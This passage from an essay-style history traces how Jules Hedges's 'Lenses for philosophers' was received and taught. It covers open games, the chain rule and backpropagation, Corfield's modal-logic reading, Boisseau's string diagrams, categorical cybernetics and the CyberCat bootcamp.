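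If the seller currently brings 1 crate, the feedback is the whole list of takings, £3, £4 and £3, and the backward map returns 2. At 2 crates it also returns 2, so the seller keeps that choice. With two players, an extra step gives each player the payoffs of their own options while holding the other's strategy fixed. When both prisoners cooperate, each sees 2 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and switches. When both defect, each sees 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and keeps defecting. Capucci proves that for games in which everyone chooses at once, the combinations of strategies at which no player needs to switch are exactly the Nash equilibria.

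The repair therefore changes where the model puts the choice but not the predictions of game theory. It also preserves part of the claim that lenses model agents. The player is now a lens whose backward map makes a choice, and it is attached to another lens that describes the game. But the modeller still has to supply the player's goal. The simplest version also lets each player see everyone else's payoffs. Capucci calls this dangerous and says a more elaborate version can avoid it.

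Even a lens with a controller and something to minimise need not describe an agent. In *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, Spivak (2026) combines a lens with adjustable parameters and a potential, a number that drives how the parameters change. Applied to a neural network, where the potential is the error, the construction gives gradient descent, with the backward map of the lens carrying the slopes. Applied to a row of connected particles, where the potential is potential energy, it gives a step-by-step version of the equation for the spread of heat. Spivak speaks of what the inside of a system can "have preferences over", but for the particles these preferences are just potential energy. Capucci and colleagues had already concluded more generally in 2021 that whether a system contains an agent depends on how someone chooses to model it.

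## How readers and teachers have used the essay

People cite "Lenses for philosophers" mainly as a guide to the history of lenses and to their confusing names. Few people have cited it in papers, and most of them had worked with Hedges or appear in the essay. Its ideas have also spread through seminars, lectures and a programming tutorial, which explain lenses in a different order from the essay.

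### Comments and corrections

In the earliest known response, just after Hedges published the essay, the computer scientist Bob Atkey pointed out that Frank Oles had defined lenses, including their laws, in 1982. Hedges added a paragraph about Oles and adjusted the count of discoveries. A search for later work citing Oles then turned up two papers in which Michael Johnson, Robert Rosebrugh and Richard Wood had already given him credit. Hedges had talked with Johnson and Rosebrugh in Nice four months earlier and had still missed this. The episode supports the essay's point that researchers overlook each other's work, and suggests that the list of discoveries may still be incomplete.

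The blog automatically posts a notice under an essay when another site links to it. Four identical notices show that a user called jxub submitted the essay to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The submission had no comments at that point, and the notices don't show whether any followed. Another notice comes from Hedges's own later post, *Symmetric polymorphic lenses (maybe)*, so counting notices would overstate outside interest. One more notice quotes a writer who complains of "conflicting terminology" and offers readers historical and etymological background.

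One reader thanked Hedges for help with "some of the intricacies" and asked what intuition for coplay Hedges had gained in 2018. No reply appears below the question. It is a fair question, because the essay says that machine learning finally made coplay intuitive but never applies the comparison to games. To complete the comparison, we can think of the altered cat photograph as a message to whatever produced the original. Coplay is likewise a message to an earlier player about what the later players' choices have left for them, such as the grower's share of the seller's takings.

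Bolt and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2019, though they still called the type of response that coplay returns "the most mysterious" of the four types in an open game.

### Citations in technical papers

At least three technical papers cite the essay as background. In a 2019 paper on generalised lenses, Spivak warns that lenses have several variants and inconsistent names, and calls the essay "a good summary". Spivak's references to earlier work begin with Oles and Valeria de Paiva, both of whom the essay discusses. Spivak thanks Hedges for "several references", so Hedges may have influenced that list. The paper also uses "lens" in the wider sense, referring to what Hedges had called bimorphic lenses "simply as *lenses*".

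Spivak's praise carries some weight, because few people know the subject better. But Spivak had proved a theorem with Hedges the year before and appears in the essay as one of the discoverers, so was hardly a detached reader. Bolt and colleagues also recommend the essay, for an "in-depth description" of the history, but Hedges is one of their paper's three authors, so the recommendation is not independent.

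Boisseau (2020), in *String diagrams for optics*, cites the essay for the uses of lenses "from machine learning to game theory". The essay itself mentions a paper on optics that Boisseau wrote with Jeremy Gibbons. Boisseau also objects that Hedges's earlier method of drawing lenses, in the 2017 paper, assumes too much to work for optics in general.

In Boisseau's alternative, one wire carries data to the right and another carries responses to the left. A third wire carries the optic's private record out of the forward map and bends back into the backward map. A diagram can contain pieces that are not optics and still be an optic as a whole, provided its outer wires have the right form. Boisseau compares this to a calculation with complex numbers that ends in a real number. Boisseau arrived at the method by asking how to express the lens laws for optics, and so, despite citing the essay for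 its applications, was also working on the laws that Hedges had set aside.

There appears to be no published criticism of the essay itself, from philosophers or anyone else.

### A philosopher asks about lenses

On 24 September 2018, Corfield (2018), a philosopher of mathematics, posted on the nForum, nLab's discussion board, to announce a first draft of an entry on lenses. A user called spitters replied with suggested sources, including "Lenses for philosophers", but nobody discussed the essay.

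Corfield was interested in a link with modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Corfield concluded from a theorem by Johnson, Rosebrugh and Wood that lawful lenses are "algebras" for possibility. In the earlier example of address records, each city can be treated as a possible world that contains the records for that city. Something is possible if it exists in at least one world. If there is a record in Leeds, the backward map can turn it into a record in York or any other city, so it takes us from "there is a record in some world" to "there is a record in this one".

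The lens laws constrain this movement between worlds. Under PutPut, for example, going to Bath and then to York gives the same result as going directly to York.

Corfield soon noticed that lawful lenses just split the data into the view and a fixed remainder. Corfield asked, "But then what's that exciting about lenses?" and wondered whether people studied more general cases. The essay, which spitters had posted two comments earlier, contains an answer in its examples of lawless lenses from logic and game theory. The possibility reading doesn't extend to those cases, because it depends on all three laws.

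nLab still lists the essay under "Further review", alongside Bartosz Milewski's book *The Dao of Functional Programming* and a later talk by Hedges. But its own account of the origins of lenses begins with Oles and leaves out Gödel. Its contributors evidently found the essay worth recommending without adopting its earliest date.

### Lenses through the chain rule

The essay opens with a joke about the number of lens tutorials, and Hedges later complains that the average one overemphasizes the van Laarhoven isomorphism, a way to pack the forward and backward maps into one function. This lets Haskell programmers join lenses with ordinary function composition, but Hedges considers it an implementation detail. The essay's explanation starts instead with Gödel's proofs, then defines a lens in words before moving on to databases, programming, games and machine learning.

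Hedges chose a different order for an online seminar given to researchers in the field on 15 April 2020, and advertised it as treating lenses "as an abstraction of the chain rule". In the slides, Hedges defines a lens in symbols, goes straight to the chain rule, and introduces optics and probability before open games. The slides do not mention Gödel. Hedges also lists a "very steep learning curve" among the disadvantages of open games.

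The chain rule gives newcomers a familiar example, but the version on the slides can mislead them. That version divides by the slope to find the change in x needed for a desired change in y. Hedges calls this "the central trick of machine learning" but labels the statement a "dubious claim". Backpropagation, the standard method for computing slopes in a neural network, multiplies by slopes instead, and participants in the discussion on the Category Theory Zulip, a chat server for researchers, agreed that it does not use the inverse. For y = x² and z = y² at x = 3, the slopes are 6 and 18. Their product is 108, so a tiny rise in x makes z rise about 108 times as much.

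The difference is clearer with two inputs. Suppose a rectangle is 3 m wide and 4 m high, and we want its area to rise by 1 m². Division doesn't determine how much to change each side, because many combinations would work. But the slopes are definite, at 4 m² of area per metre of extra width and 3 m² per metre of extra height. Both methods pass information backwards and compose like lenses, but only multiplication gives the slopes that gradient descent needs.

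Joachim Kock, a mathematician, added that this way of composing isn't specific to derivatives. It comes from substituting f(x) for y, which works for any kind of response, including payments and counter-proofs. Hedges agreed, and said that computer scientists had also rediscovered the more general lenses, whose possible responses vary with the input, under the name "containers". He dated this to the 1990s, which Kock corrected to 2003.

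A listener asked for a small, concrete example of a complete game. Hedges explained that once a game has no open connections, its simplest description is a set of strategies and a relation giving the best responses. In the prisoner's dilemma there are four pairs of choices, and the relation leads from every pair to mutual defection. A game in which one player has four options, one of which is always best, has a set and relation of the same form, so the simplest theory does not distinguish the two games. Hedges said a more elaborate version fixes this, but presents the simplest one because it is "hard enough to explain already".

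### Categorical cybernetics

The last slide previewed "categorical cybernetics", the use of category theory to study control, learning and strategic choice. In *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, Capucci (2023) credits Hedges with coining the term in 2019, after several years of work on games. Hedges moved to Glasgow the following year, and Capucci arrived at the same time to start a PhD.

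Hedges introduced the field to a wider audience in 2022, in the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*. *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* defines cybernetics as "the control theory of complex systems". Hedges and the other founders created the institute partly to make collaboration between disciplines easier than in a university. They also wanted to reclaim the word "cybernetics", which had fallen out of favour after researchers made exaggerated claims in the 1960s and 1970s.

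This introduction begins with the aims of the field and then explains its tools through backpropagation, the best-known process in which information appears to flow backwards. Hedges names optics as the mathematical tool and lists other processes that fit the same pattern, such as Bayesian inference. The last is the unnamed "secret sauce" of compositional game theory, presumably coplay, but the introduction does not explain the intuition behind coplay.

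For a lecture on 20 March 2023 in the Categories for AI series, Hedges organised the subject by example. The abstract, which the organisers posted on the Category Theory Zulip, describes the lecture as a "gentle tour" of things that "compose optically". It lists derivatives first, then revised beliefs, payoffs in games, values in reinforcement learning (where a program learns from rewards) and, near the end, updates of data, as "the original setting for lenses". That fits the history of the name, but in the essay Hedges had traced the structure back to Gödel. According to the Bayes Centre's *Introduction to categorical cybernetics* (2023), Hedges was due to give the talk again in Edinburgh on 25 April, at an event with the technology company Huawei.

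The CyberCat Institute now aims to develop theory and software for governing systems that learn and make decisions. Its recent posts include a series on designing a programming language in which every program is an optic.

### The 2024 bootcamp

The open games bootcamp from the CyberCat Institute starts by comparing two tasks, defining a large game all at once and writing a large program in assembly language, where small changes can require a lot of rewriting. Open games are more like a modern programming language with reusable modules. The tutorial teaches parametrised lenses first, then obtains ordinary lenses by leaving the controller's connections empty. In its Haskell code a lens is a pair of functions, so beginners don't have to learn the van Laarhoven isomorphism.

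The tutorial gives a plain answer to the reader's question about coplay, though it does not cite the essay. It describes the response a player passes back as utility that the player "can send to players that moved before it". A separate connection carries the player's own reward.

The tutorial's simplest player is a lens called a corner. Its forward map takes a strategy from the controller and outputs it as a move, and its backward map returns the resulting payoff to the controller. To build the prisoner's dilemma, we place two corners side by side and attach a function that turns each pair of moves into a pair of payoffs. This leaves only the connections to the controllers open. The result is the usual payoff table, with a separate payoff for each prisoner, so the two players remain distinct. The tutorial leaves the rule for how they choose to a later instalment.

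### Reading recommendations

There is no evidence that any course has assigned the essay. An open games resource page from Hedges's department at Strathclyde recommends four recorded lectures by Hedges, several papers and the textbook *Game Theory Evolving*, but not the essay.

Bruno Gavranović, who applies category theory to machine learning, keeps a directory of material on lenses. When someone on the Category Theory Zulip asked Gavranović for about three references for newcomers, he was unsure which was the best introduction but named three technical papers: Spivak's on generalised lenses, *Categories of Optics* and *Profunctor Optics: A Categorical Update*. He added that readable blog posts can build intuition before the papers, and recommended some of his own, but did not name Hedges's essay. Newcomers who follow this advice may still find the essay, since Spivak recommends it just before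 defining a lens.
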